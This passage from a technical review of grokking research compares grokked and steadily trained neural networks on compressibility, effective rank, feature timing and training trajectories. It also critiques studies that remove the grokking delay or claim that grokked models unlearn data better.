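Most of these measures have not yet been applied to the grokked and normally trained networks this report compares. The table lists what each study compared and whether the measure changes when a few working neurons are duplicated many times without changing the network's width.

| Measure | Affected by copying neurons? | Networks compared | Matched pairs? |
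|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | Yes | Grokked and steadily trained | Yes |
| Inequality of weights (Gini coefficient) | Yes | Grokked and steadily trained | Yes |
| LLC | Hardly | Grokked and steadily trained; Pythia checkpoints | Yes, in Manning-Coe and colleagues |
| Weight norm for a given output | No | Random labels and generalising | No |
| Linear mapping number | No | Stages of the same run | No |
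| Description length | Hardly | Grokked and never generalising | No |
| Effective rank of weights, output-based counts | No | Grokked and never generalising | No |
| Spectrum of features | No | Fast and slow generalisers | No, architecture or weight decay differs |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all weights are the same size and close to 1 when a few are far larger than the rest. Manning-Coe and colleagues found that it rises with compressibility, but this adds little independent support to the compressibility results, because deleting the smallest weights works best when the sizes are very unequal. They also discuss how the LLC relates to pruning, but not whether it differs between grokked and steadily trained networks.

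Description length would be the most useful measure to add. It doesn't require choosing between large and small weights in advance, and its low-rank step can merge duplicate neurons that magnitude pruning must keep. If the steadily trained addition networks also had shorter descriptions than the grokked ones at the same relative change in outputs, they would contain less information. If the descriptions were equally long, the grokked networks would probably hold the same information spread over more weights.

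## When features and compression appear during training

A network's features and encoding keep changing after it has learned its task, so the result of a comparison can depend on when the networks are measured. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026), two groups of networks trained on addition modulo 59 had similarly compact embeddings when they reached 90% test accuracy, with effective ranks of 46 and 48. After 200,000 training steps, the ranks were 42 and 12, so the second group's embeddings had become much more compact.

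It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, because two networks that will end up alike can look different when one generalised long ago and the other has only just done so. A grokked and a steadily trained network will be at these different stages at some point, since they generalise at different times.

### Features during the plateau

In the addition networks of Manning-Coe and colleagues, the mean IPR, which measures how periodic the weights are, rises throughout the plateau while test accuracy and loss do not improve. Gromov had seen similar hidden progress, as had Nanda and colleagues in their networks. A rising IPR is weak evidence by itself, because IPR also rises in networks that only memorise.

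*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* shows the order of events more clearly by repeating Nanda and colleagues' frequency ablations throughout training, in 29 transformers that grokked addition modulo 97. With only the main frequencies left in the outputs, the training loss had completed half its fall about 2,000 steps before the network reached 95% test accuracy. With only those frequencies removed, the training loss had completed half its rise about 1,000 steps before the network reached that accuracy. So the transformers had a largely working periodic mechanism about 1,000 steps before they lost most of their memorised answers.

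The Ising networks behave differently. To follow a whole layer through training, Manning-Coe and colleagues combine the correlations of its neurons into one number:

r̃ = (1/|L|) Σ_k w_k |r_k|

Here r_k is the correlation between neuron k's pre-activation and a quantity such as the energy, w_k is the neuron's share of the layer's total absolute pre-activation, and |L| is the number of neurons in the layer. The weighting stops neurons with very small pre-activations from dominating the result. The shares add up to 1, so dividing by |L| only changes the scale. For the energy, the magnetisation and the absolute magnetisation, the weighted measure is roughly constant in every layer throughout the plateau. The network's representation of the energy improves only when the network generalises.

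Manning-Coe and colleagues conclude that whether features develop during the plateau depends on the task. That may be right, but their measure covers only three quantities, and a network could learn some other property of the snapshots while all three correlations stay the same.

Chou and colleagues measure how well organised a network's hidden activity is without having to guess the feature. They group the activity by the right answer and project it onto random directions. The critical dimension is roughly the number of directions needed for a straight boundary to separate two of the groups at least half the time, and a lower number means the activity is better organised. Unlike a linear probe, which finds the best boundary, the critical dimension shows how many directions would do nearly as well.

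They measured critical dimension in a multilayer perceptron and a transformer trained on each of three algorithmic tasks: modular addition, combining two reorderings of five objects, and working out whether the product of three hidden entries in a list of 40 is 1 or −1. Across these cases, about 20 to 80% of the total fall in critical dimension on the training data, and 5 to 50% on the test data, came before test accuracy reached 5% of its eventual maximum. The evidence for early progress is therefore solid on training examples but uneven on new ones, where the early share of the fall was sometimes only about 5%.

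The Ising result doesn't directly contradict this, because nobody has computed the critical dimension of the Ising networks. There is some reason to expect a real difference, though, because the Ising set-up resembles the MNIST example in which Chou and colleagues found that features got worse during the plateau. Enlarged weights may produce a plateau with little useful learning, unlike the plateaus in algorithmic tasks, where networks learn gradually.

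Chou and colleagues also look at how training and test examples differ during the plateau. Let K_ij be the product of the hidden activity vectors for examples i and j, which is large when the two are similar. With two possible answers, let Y_ij be 1 if the examples have the same answer and −1 if they don't. The alignment between activity and answers is

alignment = Σ K_ij Y_ij / (‖K‖ ‖Y‖)

High alignment means that examples with the same answer produce similar activity, so a new readout trained from zero would learn quickly at first. In the grokking runs, alignment is much higher for training examples than for test examples during the plateau. The gap is typically largest after training accuracy reaches 100% and before test accuracy begins to rise, and then it shrinks. In comparable runs without grokking, the largest gap is much smaller.

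Chou and colleagues interpret the gap as a bias in the readout, which adapts to the training examples before the features are ready. But the formula contains only the hidden activity and the answers, not the readout's weights, so the gap could equally mean that the features themselves separate training examples better than new ones.

The controls are also imperfect. In the reordering task, the grokking perceptron trained on 42% of the data and its control on 75%. In the hidden-entries task, the grokking network trained on 1,200 examples and its control on 5,000. More training data would narrow the gap between familiar and new examples even if grokking played no part. The two modular addition transformers are the best matched. Both trained on 60% of the input pairs, but the starting scale of their last layers differed, and their learning rates differed almost sevenfold.

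In both of Manning-Coe and colleagues' tasks, the networks keep refining their main feature well after accuracy and loss have levelled off, whether they grokked or learned steadily. Comparing the two kinds of network soon after grokking would therefore be particularly misleading, because the steadily trained network would have had longer to refine its features.

### A brief peak in compressibility

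Manning-Coe and colleagues also pruned their networks at different points in training. In modular addition, compressibility peaks shortly after generalisation and then settles at a lower level. The peak is 67% above the final level in the grokking run and 50% above it in the steady run. This means that the average share of weights the network needs is 40% lower at the peak than at the end in the grokking run, and a third lower in the steady run.

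The peak appeared in all the addition runs, including those with batches of 200 examples, which have no compressive regime. So it is a separate effect from the differences between finished networks. It also occurred without grokking, although it was somewhat larger in the grokking runs. In the Ising task, the grokked network's compressibility also peaks soon after accuracy levels off, but then declines only slightly.

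Comparing the networks at the wrong moment could therefore show a false advantage for grokking. Suppose a grokked and a steadily trained network both end with a compressibility of 4. If we pruned both when the grokked network was at its peak and the other had already settled, we would measure 6.7 for the grokked network and 4 for the other.

Two things may explain why the peak in compressibility doesn't last. One is the conflict between clean waves and pruning, which would fit with compressibility falling as the IPR rises. The other is a temporary effect of growing margins. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, perceptrons also looked more compact for a while after generalisation as their margins grew, although their outputs depended on as many directions as before. If the same happened in Manning-Coe and colleagues' networks, part of their peak would reflect growing margins rather than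 a more compact encoding.

### Rank compression and the onset of generalisation

According to several explanations of grokking, a network generalises because it is becoming simpler. If so, the long plateau might be the time the network needs to form a compact encoding. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* tests this idea by measuring when effective rank falls and by imposing a low rank from the start.

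All 29 transformers fitted their training data within 250 steps, but they reached 95% test accuracy anywhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000. This spread shows whether compression follows the fit to the training data or the rise in test accuracy. Weight decay complicates the measurement because it shrinks the starting weights to 2% of their size by step 4,000. This alone lowers the effective rank of the matrix leading into the transformer's neurons to about 60% of its initial value, so the study counts only changes after step 4,000.

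After step 4,000 the rank drops a second time, more sharply. This drop is steepest on average 905 steps (standard deviation 506) after the network reaches 95% test accuracy, whether it generalises early or late. From step 4,000 to the end of training, the rank fell by about 60% in networks that grokked and by only 15 to 23% in seven that never did. So long training with weight decay is not enough to produce the larger drop, which depends on the network finding the rule.

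However, the drop begins before generalisation is complete, about 1,900 steps before the 95% mark, when test accuracy averages 34%. 63% of the drop comes after that mark. Compression comes earlier by another measure, the number of directions needed to keep the outputs within 10%. In three of the four matrices studied, this number is halfway through its fall 740 to 960 steps before the 95% mark. Whether compression comes before or after generalisation therefore depends on the measure and the thresholds chosen.

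The two events are more clearly separated in the perceptrons, which resemble Manning-Coe and colleagues' addition networks. The perceptrons reached 95% test accuracy at about step 12,600, and their effective rank first dropped 1% below its maximum at about step 19,000. In between, they got every unseen sum right but had not yet compressed by this measure. The order was the same in all 45 runs, which covered addition with two moduli as well as multiplication. This shows that a network can generalise without its rank falling first.

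Timing alone can't rule out that low rank helps, so the study also limited the rank directly. It replaced a weight matrix W with a product AB in which A has only r columns, which keeps the rank of W from exceeding r. Writing W as a product changes how it trains even without a limit on rank, so the fair comparison is with a product whose r is too large to limit the rank. The table gives the results for transformers, with five runs per row. The average includes only the runs that generalised.

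| Matrix | Largest possible rank | Runs that generalised | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matrix replaced | Full | 5 | 10,500 |
| Input to the neurons | Full | 5 | 14,100 |
| Input to the neurons | 32 | 5 | 14,350 |
| Input to the neurons | 24 | 4 | 16,312 |
| Input to the neurons | 16 | 3 | 16,417 |
| Input to the neurons | 8 | 1 | 12,500 |
| Embedding | Full | 5 | 18,050 |
| Embedding | 32 | 1 | 15,750 |
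| Embedding | 24 | 4 | 16,312 |
| Embedding | 16 | 0 | – |
| Embedding | 8 | 0 | – |

Most of these limits leave enough room for the finished solution, which needs only about 13 directions in the first matrix and 8 in the second, yet they didn't help. Some averages in the lower rows are below those of the controls, but they exclude the failed runs, which would probably have been the slowest. Five runs per row are too few to conclude much from the odd result that a limit of 24 on the embedding did better than a limit of 32.

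In the perceptrons, replacing the first matrix with an unrestricted product of matrices cut the time to generalise from about 12,500 steps to 1,700. Limiting the product's rank to 64 raised the time to 2,450 steps, so low rank slowed grokking. Without the unrestricted product as a control, low rank would have appeared to make grokking five times faster. A penalty on the sum of the singular values lowered the effective rank from 116 to 79 well before generalisation, and it also delayed generalisation by about 3,500 steps.

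These experiments show that giving a network a low rank early doesn't make it generalise sooner. They are weaker evidence against the broader idea that gradual pressure towards simplicity drives grokking, because a rank limit restricts the route to the solution as well as the solution. A network may need extra directions during training even if it discards them later. Weight decay applies this gradual pressure, and every run in the table used it. The experiments also show that a compact encoding can form after the network has learned the rule, so it doesn't have to result from a long plateau.

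### Compression after generalisation

To find out how long compression continues, Truong's main experiments trained perceptrons with an embedding on addition and multiplication modulo 59, with total weight norm fixed at one of several levels. At every level where the networks fully generalised, the effective rank of the embedding kept falling after they reached 90% test accuracy. At that point, the rank was typically three to five times its final value. It fell from about 50 to 7 in the fastest networks and from about 10 to 4 in the slowest. In the opening example, the group whose rank stayed at 42 reached only about 99% test accuracy, so it never fully generalised.

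Truong dates compression to the first step at which the rank has completed 90% of its remaining fall. The median delay after generalisation was 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to generalise. The ratio of delay to generalisation time depends on the 90% threshold, but the delay was always at least 10,000 steps. Transformers showed the same pattern with a smaller error, as their embeddings had about 1.3 times their final rank when they generalised. Their median delay was 27,000 steps, but this estimate is rougher because only 16 of the 21 transformers in the main comparison reached 90% test accuracy.

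A delay of more than 10,000 steps is compatible with the 905 steps in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, because one figure marks when the rank is falling fastest and the other when the fall is nearly over.

The studies also measure the fall in rank from different starting points. Suppose a transformer's effective rank starts at 100. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, weight decay reduces it to about 60 by step 4,000, and the later drop reduces it to 24. If 63% of that later drop comes after generalisation, the rank is about 47 when the network generalises, so 70% of the total fall from 100 has already happened. Truong reports 87% for a transformer without layer normalisation, which is reasonably close given that the figure refers to a different matrix.

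Adding layer normalisation to that transformer lowered the share of compression that came before generalisation from 87% to 25%. Truong suspected that this was because normalisation makes the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs. Truong tested this by normalising only the scale of each embedding, with the criteria for success set in advance. The share was 90%, close to the original 87%, so the explanation failed. These runs used few seeds, but they suggest that the timing of compression depends on the architecture as well as on grokking.

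Even a long run can end too soon, because a value that appears settled may still change. In some perceptrons with weak weight decay, the rank levelled off at about 22 after generalisation. Much later, the weight norm roughly doubled and the rank fell to about 4.

In their main comparison, Manning-Coe and colleagues measure networks at the end of training, which is unlikely to be too early for the grokked ones. By one of their estimates, the plateau ends at about epoch 47 of 1,000 in modular addition and epoch 6,300 of 100,000 in the Ising task. That leaves roughly 133,000 further steps in modular addition and 94,000 in the Ising task, several times Truong's typical delays. They also describe compressibility as reaching a steady level after its peak. A shortage of time is also a poor explanation for the grokked addition network's lower IPR, since the plateau took up less than 5% of its run.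 Some doubt remains because their weight decay in modular addition is very weak, so slow changes could take longer than in Truong's networks.

Most of this evidence comes from networks that grokked, but the shortest-path network in *MINAR* also compressed late, without a plateau. The network has 18,240 connections and repeatedly updates each point's distance from the start using its neighbours' distances. It trained on graphs with at most six points and generalised to graphs with up to 200 almost as soon as its training loss levelled off, by about epoch 1,000.

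The study then looked for a small set of connections that could do the task alone:

| Epoch | Connections in the set | Test loss using only the set |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73 | 0.0578 |
| 2,000 | 31 | 0.0565 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 0.0545 |

The test loss hardly changed while the number of connections fell by 86%. The ten that remained match the smallest solution that theory predicts, and the network fails completely without them. At epoch 1,000, the network needed the extra connections to find paths, and they were not left over from memorising. Training later replaced that method with one that uses fewer connections.

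The final set of ten connections worked on its own only from about epoch 3,000, so anyone tracking only those connections would have wrongly concluded that generalisation was delayed. In a version of the task where each point had to compare its distance with its neighbours' in a separate step, the smallest set didn't appear until about epoch 18,000.

Training penalised the sum of the absolute values of the network's weights, which probably explains much of the speed and extent of the shrinkage. The result still shows that a gap between generalising and becoming compact is not evidence of grokking.

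### The path through parameter space

Manning-Coe and colleagues also treat a network's weights as a point moving through a space with one dimension per weight. Ordinary distance in this space can be misleading, because a large change in one weight may barely affect the outputs while a small change in another may alter them greatly. So they use the Fisher information metric, which scales each change using the same sensitivity scores, g_ii, as Fisher pruning.

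For the change s in the weights between two saved checkpoints, the step size is

|s| = √(Σ_i g_ii s_i²)

and the cosine similarity of two steps s and s′ is

cos(s, s′) = Σ_i g_ii s_i s′_i / (|s| |s′|)

The cosine is 1 if the steps point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a network has two weights with sensitivities of 900 and 1, and takes one step of (0.01, 0.1) and another of (0.01, −0.1). The steps are almost opposite in ordinary geometry, with a cosine of −0.98, but their cosine is 0.8 under the Fisher metric because both change the more sensitive weight by the same amount.

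The full metric also has a term for every pair of weights, about 30 billion entries for the addition network. Manning-Coe and colleagues leave these terms out, so their simplified formula can count weight changes that don't affect the output. For example, if the output depends only on u + v, raising u and lowering v by the same amount changes nothing, but the formula still gives a positive step size. They repeated the analysis with ordinary distances and got similar curves with less pronounced features, so the main patterns don't depend on the metric.

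Step size generally falls during training, but in grokking runs it temporarily rises. The rise lasts from about epoch 2,300 to 6,300 in the Ising task and from 20 to 47 in modular addition, roughly when accuracy indicates grokking. Since Manning-Coe and colleagues compute step size from training data, the end of the rise might make it possible to tell without test data that a network has generalised. However, steady runs have a similar but smaller rise, and Manning-Coe and colleagues didn't check networks that memorise without ever generalising.

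They also split the weights by their sensitivity in the finished network. At the start of a grokking run, the weights that end up unimportant move further than the important ones. After generalisation, the important weights move further. This is expected if much of the early movement is the shrinking of weights that the finished network doesn't need.

The paper bases its claim that grokking networks follow a straight path on the cosine between consecutive steps. In both tasks and both kinds of training, the cosine peaks around when the network learns, then falls to near zero as the weights begin to fluctuate randomly. In the Ising task, the grokking run peaks close to 1, well above the steady run. In modular addition, the grokking run peaks later than the steady one, but Manning-Coe and colleagues report no comparable difference in height. The abstract and introduction nevertheless describe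 a straight path for grokking in general.

A high cosine between neighbouring steps also doesn't guarantee a straight path, because even a cosine of 0.99 allows an 8° turn from one step to the next. The rise in step size in the Ising task covers about 20 checkpoints, and 8° turns in the same direction at each of them would add up to more than 150°.

A second test is more convincing because it uses a fixed target, the origin, where all weights are zero. Uniform weight decay would shrink every weight by the same proportion and so move the network straight towards the origin. Manning-Coe and colleagues therefore measure the cosine between each step and the direction of the origin. A positive value means the weights are shrinking overall, although one sentence in the paper has the signs reversed. In the grokking Ising run, the cosine approaches 1 early in training. In the steady Ising run, it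 is slightly negative, so the weights grow a little. In modular addition, both kinds of network first move slightly away from the origin and later slightly towards it, and the cosine stays much lower than in the grokking Ising run.

This helps explain why the Ising features don't change during the plateau. If we shrink all the weights of a ReLU network in the same proportion and ignore its biases, each neuron's pre-activation shrinks by a constant factor, so its correlation with the energy stays the same. The order of the outputs also stays the same, so test accuracy can't change either.

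Shrinking the weights lowers the network's confidence. The Ising network has four layers of weights, so halving them all divides its outputs by 16. If the right answer led by 16, the lead drops to 1, and the loss on that example rises from about 0.0000001 to 0.31. The training data then strongly influence the weights again, and features can start to improve. This would produce a long flat stretch followed by a sudden change.

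In practice, when weight decay dominates, standard implementations of Adam shrink weights by roughly equal amounts rather than in equal proportions. If the starting weights are spread evenly around zero, the ordinary cosine between such a step and the direction of the origin is about 0.87. The path would still be nearly straight, but small weights would reach zero before large ones.

Uniform shrinking can't be the main process in modular addition, because it would leave the IPR unchanged and the IPR rises. Manning-Coe and colleagues attribute the contrast to the task, but their training settings could explain much of it. Weight decay is more than 3,000 times as strong in the Ising runs, and the addition network's small batches add random turns to its path. Training the addition network on all its data at once with stronger decay, and the Ising network with weaker decay, would show whether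 the straight path comes from the task or the training settings.

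## Whether removing the delay changes the result

Removing the delay is another way to test what it contributes. If a network that normally groks generalises early and still learns the same features, the delay wasn't needed to produce them. A difference in features would be harder to interpret, because every method of removing the delay also changes something else, such as the loss or the training steps, which could alter the features by itself. A match is also weak evidence if the method specifies which features the network should learn.

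### Retraining part of a grokked network

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that can learn the task well on their own. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, used this idea to remove the delay:

1. Train a network on 40% of the sums modulo 67 until it has grokked.
2. Delete the 60% of its weights with the smallest absolute values.
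3. Return the other weights to the values they had before training.
4. Train this smaller network, which they call a grokked ticket.

The ticket becomes accurate on unseen sums at nearly the same time as the original network fits its training data. The time it takes to reach 95% test accuracy, divided by the time it takes to reach 95% training accuracy, falls sharply and is lowest when 70% of the weights are deleted. Speeding up the whole run evenly would leave this ratio unchanged, so the ticket isn't just faster at everything. Tickets with many deleted weights take longer to fit their training data, and with 90% deleted they can't generalise. Tickets also shortened the delay in transformers and on tasks other than modular arithmetic.

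Full networks with the same starting weight norm as a ticket did not generalise faster, and neither did equally sparse networks selected by other pruning methods. The speedup therefore depends on which connections remain. But finding those connections still requires training a network through the plateau, because tickets taken before epoch 25,000, when the original network had not yet generalised, never generalise fully.

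The choice of connections may also supply the features. In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues turned a memorising network into a generalising one by switching off some of its weights, without changing the others. A ticket may therefore start with part of the solution built in, which would help explain why tickets have periodic weights too. A ticket's small size isn't evidence that fast learning produces compact networks, because the researchers deleted 60% of the weights themselves.

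Tickets could still provide a well-matched comparison. If we delete the same 60% of weights from the trained original, it has the same connections as the ticket, and those connections started from the same values. We could then compare the two networks' frequencies neuron by neuron and prune both further. Any remaining difference would come from training, including the deleted weights' influence on the original.

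### Supplying the structure in advance

*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) trains a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 97 and gives it information about the structure of the task. To do this, Howe sorts the training examples into groups and adds a loss term that rewards the network for producing similar hidden activity within each group. The table shows the results within 50,000 epochs for different groupings, pooled over three strengths of this term (two for most of the runs with random groupings).

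| Examples in the same group share | Runs that generalised | Fastest run (epochs) |
|---|---|---|
| No grouping (ordinary training) | 10 of 10 | 5,500 |
| The sum, a + b | 22 of 30 | 2,000 |
| The difference, a − b | 14 of 15 | 12,950 |
| A random label | 0 of 20 | – |

Grouping by a − b is wrong for addition, but it needs the same waves:

cos(ω(a − b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) + sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

Only the middle sign differs from the formula for a + b. A network can satisfy a random grouping only by memorising it. Howe also reports an experiment that grouped examples by size. That grouping follows a regular pattern, but waves represent it poorly, and only 1 of 15 runs generalised. An extra term therefore seems to block generalisation when it requires features that the addition algorithm can't use.

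Even the correct grouping made generalisation less reliable than ordinary training. The extra term increased the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150, and ordinary training at those norms failed in all 15 runs. When Howe kept the extra term but forced the norm to follow that of an ordinary run with the same seed, all ten runs generalised, at a median of 6.6 times the ordinary speed. Since the norms matched, this speed-up must come from the extra term. Fixing the norm at 45 gave a larger speed-up, 8.6 times. Howe did not test that norm without the extra term, so part of the gain may come from the lower norm, which can speed up grokking by itself.

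Howe also measured the share of the embedding's Fourier power in its eight strongest frequencies, which would be 17% if all frequencies were equally strong. Another measure was how much more similar the hidden activity was for sums with the same answer than for other sums. In all 51 runs that generalised, at least one of these measures rose above a set threshold before test accuracy reached 95%.

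This is good evidence that the time needed to form features helps set the length of the delay, but much weaker evidence about whether the delay shapes the features. Howe used CKA to compare each run with its own final state, not to compare fast runs with slow ones, and did not measure compactness. The extra term also directly rewards grouping sums by their answer, so that grouping would be unsurprising in a fast network.

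### Changing how the network trains

A method that doesn't specify the features would be a better test. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, observe that a layer's gradient is usually much stronger in some directions than in others. If the network needs the weak directions to generalise, it has to wait for them. Their method splits the gradient matrix G into directions U and V and strengths S, then sets all the strengths to 1:

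G = USVᵀ becomes UVᵀ

In a simple linear model, the remaining error in a direction shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηs at each step, where η is the learning rate and s is the strength of that direction. With η = 0.1, the error halves in about 7 steps if s = 1, but in about 6,900 steps if s = 0.001. With a closely related update rule that equalises the strengths, the error halves in about 7 steps in both directions. Both update rules converge to the same solution, so removing the delay does not change the result in this model.

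That guarantee doesn't apply to neural networks. The table shows how much equalising the gradients speeds them up, and gives results for another method, GrokAlign, from *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*. Sparse parity is the task of finding the product of a few hidden entries in a list of 1s and −1s.

| Method | Task | Ordinary training | Accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised gradients | Addition modulo 97, one hidden layer | 5,392 epochs | 116 epochs |
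| Equalised gradients | Multiplication modulo 97, transformer | 55,780 steps | 1,170 steps |
| Equalised gradients | MNIST | 43,100 steps | 700 steps |
| GrokAlign | Modular addition | 265 epochs | 166 epochs |
| GrokAlign | Sparse parity | 2,000 epochs | 101 epochs |
| GrokAlign | MNIST, cross-entropy loss | 2,070 epochs | 329 epochs |

For addition, equalising the gradients reduces the number of epochs 46-fold but the running time only 14-fold, because each epoch takes about three times as long.

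Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob also plotted how the weights moved during training. For modular addition and multiplication, fast and slow training ended in different regions, at about the same distance from the starting point. In sparse parity, slow training eventually moved towards the region where the fast network had generalised. Networks with different weights can still learn the same features. On MNIST, the fast network finished with 91.9% validation accuracy and the slow one with 89.0%, so their behaviour did differ. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob didn't compare the networks' features or compactness.

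The faster network may learn the same kind of feature but encode it less compactly. When Sager and colleagues equalised the gradients of individual neurons, their networks still used waves to add but tolerated much less pruning. Equalising directions is a different intervention, but it could similarly spread the computation over more of the network.

GrokAlign adds a penalty to the loss instead of changing the gradient. The penalty applies to the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Near a training example x, a ReLU network without constant terms computes

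f(x) = J_x x

Any part of J_x that responds only to changes at right angles to x has no effect on the output for x. The ordinary loss therefore creates no pressure to remove that part, but the penalty does. The penalty acts throughout training and makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input, so the finished network could easily differ from one that grokked without it. The comparison of accelerated runs covers only the number of epochs they needed.

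These speed-ups also depend heavily on the set-up. Grokfast, which strengthens the slowly changing part of the gradient, was 61 times as fast as ordinary training on Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob's transformer, but gave no significant improvement in the modular addition runs with GrokAlign.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) directly encourage a compact encoding. They train a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's hidden activity, and penalise the first network when the reconstruction is poor. With weight decay, the penalty reduced the median number of steps a transformer needed to grok division modulo 97 about 12-fold, from roughly 79,000. They also trained two networks to draw the same butterfly, one with the penalty and one without. The pictures were almost identical, but the neurons of the penalised network followed the butterfly's symmetry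 much more closely. The penalty itself caused this difference, so if a network accelerated this way differed from one that grokked after the usual delay, it would be hard to attribute the difference to the missing delay.

Using a smaller network can also avoid the delay. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on half of all divisions modulo a prime. They estimate that these transformers can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. The training answers for division modulo 113 contain about 43,000 bits, so a transformer would need around 55,000 parameters to memorise them. Transformers somewhat larger than this could memorise the data but still generalised without a delay.

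Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and generalising. To measure memorisation separately, they trained the same transformers on random labels, and the number of epochs needed was roughly

12 × e^(11.1f)

where f is the size of the data in bits divided by the network's capacity. A network with twice the capacity it needs takes about 3,100 epochs to memorise the data, while one with ten times the capacity takes about 37. The time to generalise falls less steeply with size, so large networks memorise first and then grok.

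A small network that learns steadily and a large network that groks are poorly matched for comparing features, and Song and Ye focus on learning times. In practice, though, using a small network that generalises at once may avoid both the delay and the need for pruning.

### The claim that grokked networks unlearn better

The delay might be worthwhile if grokking improves networks in some other way. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* tests this for machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained network behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. The main experiments use image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and try to make them forget 15% or 50% of the training images from two of the classes. The study tests five unlearning methods. The simplest, gradient ascent, changes the weights to increase the loss on the images to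 forget. Another, SCRUB, trains a copy of the network to match the original's outputs on the images to keep and differ from them on the images to forget.

The main baseline is an earlier checkpoint of the same run, not a separately trained network of equal accuracy. With a ResNet, a type of image network, the earlier checkpoint had a test accuracy of 73.7%, compared with 80.7% after grokking. It was also right on only 79% of the training images it was meant to keep, so it had not reached the plateau, and the comparison is between a partly trained network and a fully trained one.

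The grokked network did better. After SCRUB with the 15% forget set, its accuracy on the images to forget fell from 100% to 79.5%, close to its 81.9% accuracy on test images. That is roughly what we'd want, since forgotten images should be about as hard as unseen ones. The earlier checkpoint's accuracy on the images to forget fell only from 86.3% to 85.4%. But this checkpoint had memorised less before SCRUB, and a steadily trained network that had fitted all its data might behave like the grokked one.

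An appendix includes a closer comparison using photographs of house numbers. It adds separately trained "spline" networks with almost the same test accuracy as the grokked networks, and networks retrained without the images to be forgotten. The table shows accuracy before and after gradient ascent with a 15% forget set.

| Network | Test images, before | Test images, after | Forgotten images, after |
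|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 89.6% | 24.8% | 11.8% |
| Spline network | 92.7% | 14.5% | 15.9% |
| Grokked network | 92.8% | 48.3% | 6.4% |
| Retrained without the images | – | 84.6% | 84.0% |

The spline and grokked networks both fit all their training data, so training accuracy alone can't explain why the grokked network kept so much more of its performance. The gradients from the images to forget and the images to keep had a cosine similarity of 0.82 in the spline network and 0.43 in the grokked one, so changes aimed at one set should interfere less with the other in the grokked network.

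However, it isn't clear what distinguishes the spline networks. The study describes them as applying a different linear function in each region of the input space, but any ReLU network does this. They are separate networks that are as accurate as the grokked ones, but we can't tell whether the two differ only in how they learned.

The study also treats lower accuracy on the forgotten images as always better, although the retrained network still gets 84% of them right. Judged against the retrained network, all three networks in the table failed badly, including the grokked one, which lost almost half of its accuracy on test images. Some other entries are hard to explain. For example, fine-tuning on the remaining training images raised the earlier checkpoint's test accuracy from 89.6% to 99.2%.

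A network may get some of the advantage without grokking. The study also included a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. After unlearning by gradient ascent, this network had 41% to 47% accuracy on the test images and the images it was meant to retain, compared with about 48% for the grokked network and 25% to 29% for the earlier checkpoint. With a different unlearning method, though, it did no better than the earlier checkpoint.

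### Evidence from larger networks

The same study provides the largest-scale evidence, from Phi-1.5, a language model with about 1.3 billion parameters. The model never grokked as a whole during 100 epochs of training on questions and answers about fictional authors, so *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* calls an individual example "locally grokked" if its loss fell by less than 0.01 after epoch 20, and "ungrokked" if it fell by more than 0.5. After gradient ascent to unlearn 50 examples, a score for how much of the forgotten text an attacker could extract fell from 0.60 to 0.34 for locally grokked examples and to 0.52 for ungrokked ones.

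This labelling almost reverses the meaning of grokking, because the "grokked" examples are the ones that the model had learned early, with no plateau. The loss is also computed on training examples, so it measures fit rather than generalisation. The result suggests that examples learned early are easier to forget, but it is not evidence for delayed generalisation.

The study's other larger tests use image networks, including some trained on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In the ImageNet tests, the spline network starts with higher accuracy than the grokked one (89.2% against 84.8%), so the two are not closely matched. None of these experiments compares a grokked network with a steadily trained one that has the same architecture, data and final accuracy.

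### Whether to avoid grokking

Manning-Coe and colleagues find no practical advantage in their two tasks that would make up for the extra training grokking needs, so they advise avoiding it if their results generalise. The unlearning study doesn't refute this, because its main comparison would favour long training even if grokking had no benefit. To test for a benefit, one would train a steady learner for as many steps as the grokked network and then apply the same unlearning methods to both.

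Shorter training is a stronger reason to avoid grokking than compactness is. A steadily trained network is more compact only at some settings, but reaching the same accuracy sooner is useful whether or not the network can be pruned further. The savings range from nearly all of the training in Power and colleagues' division example to less than 5% in Manning-Coe and colleagues' addition runs.

Removing the delay also has drawbacks. Howe's method requires knowing the right grouping in advance and makes each epoch take about 1.5 times as long. Adding Grokfast to Howe's method at the usual strength prevented all ten runs from generalising. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob found that equalising gradients made the transformer's training unstable unless they used an approximate version. Using smaller starting weights or a smaller network is simpler where it works.

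Even when a run avoids the plateau, it may be worth training past the point where the network generalises. Compression can continue long afterwards, so a fast run that ends at epoch 116 could finish with a less compact encoding than a slow one that ends at epoch 10,000.
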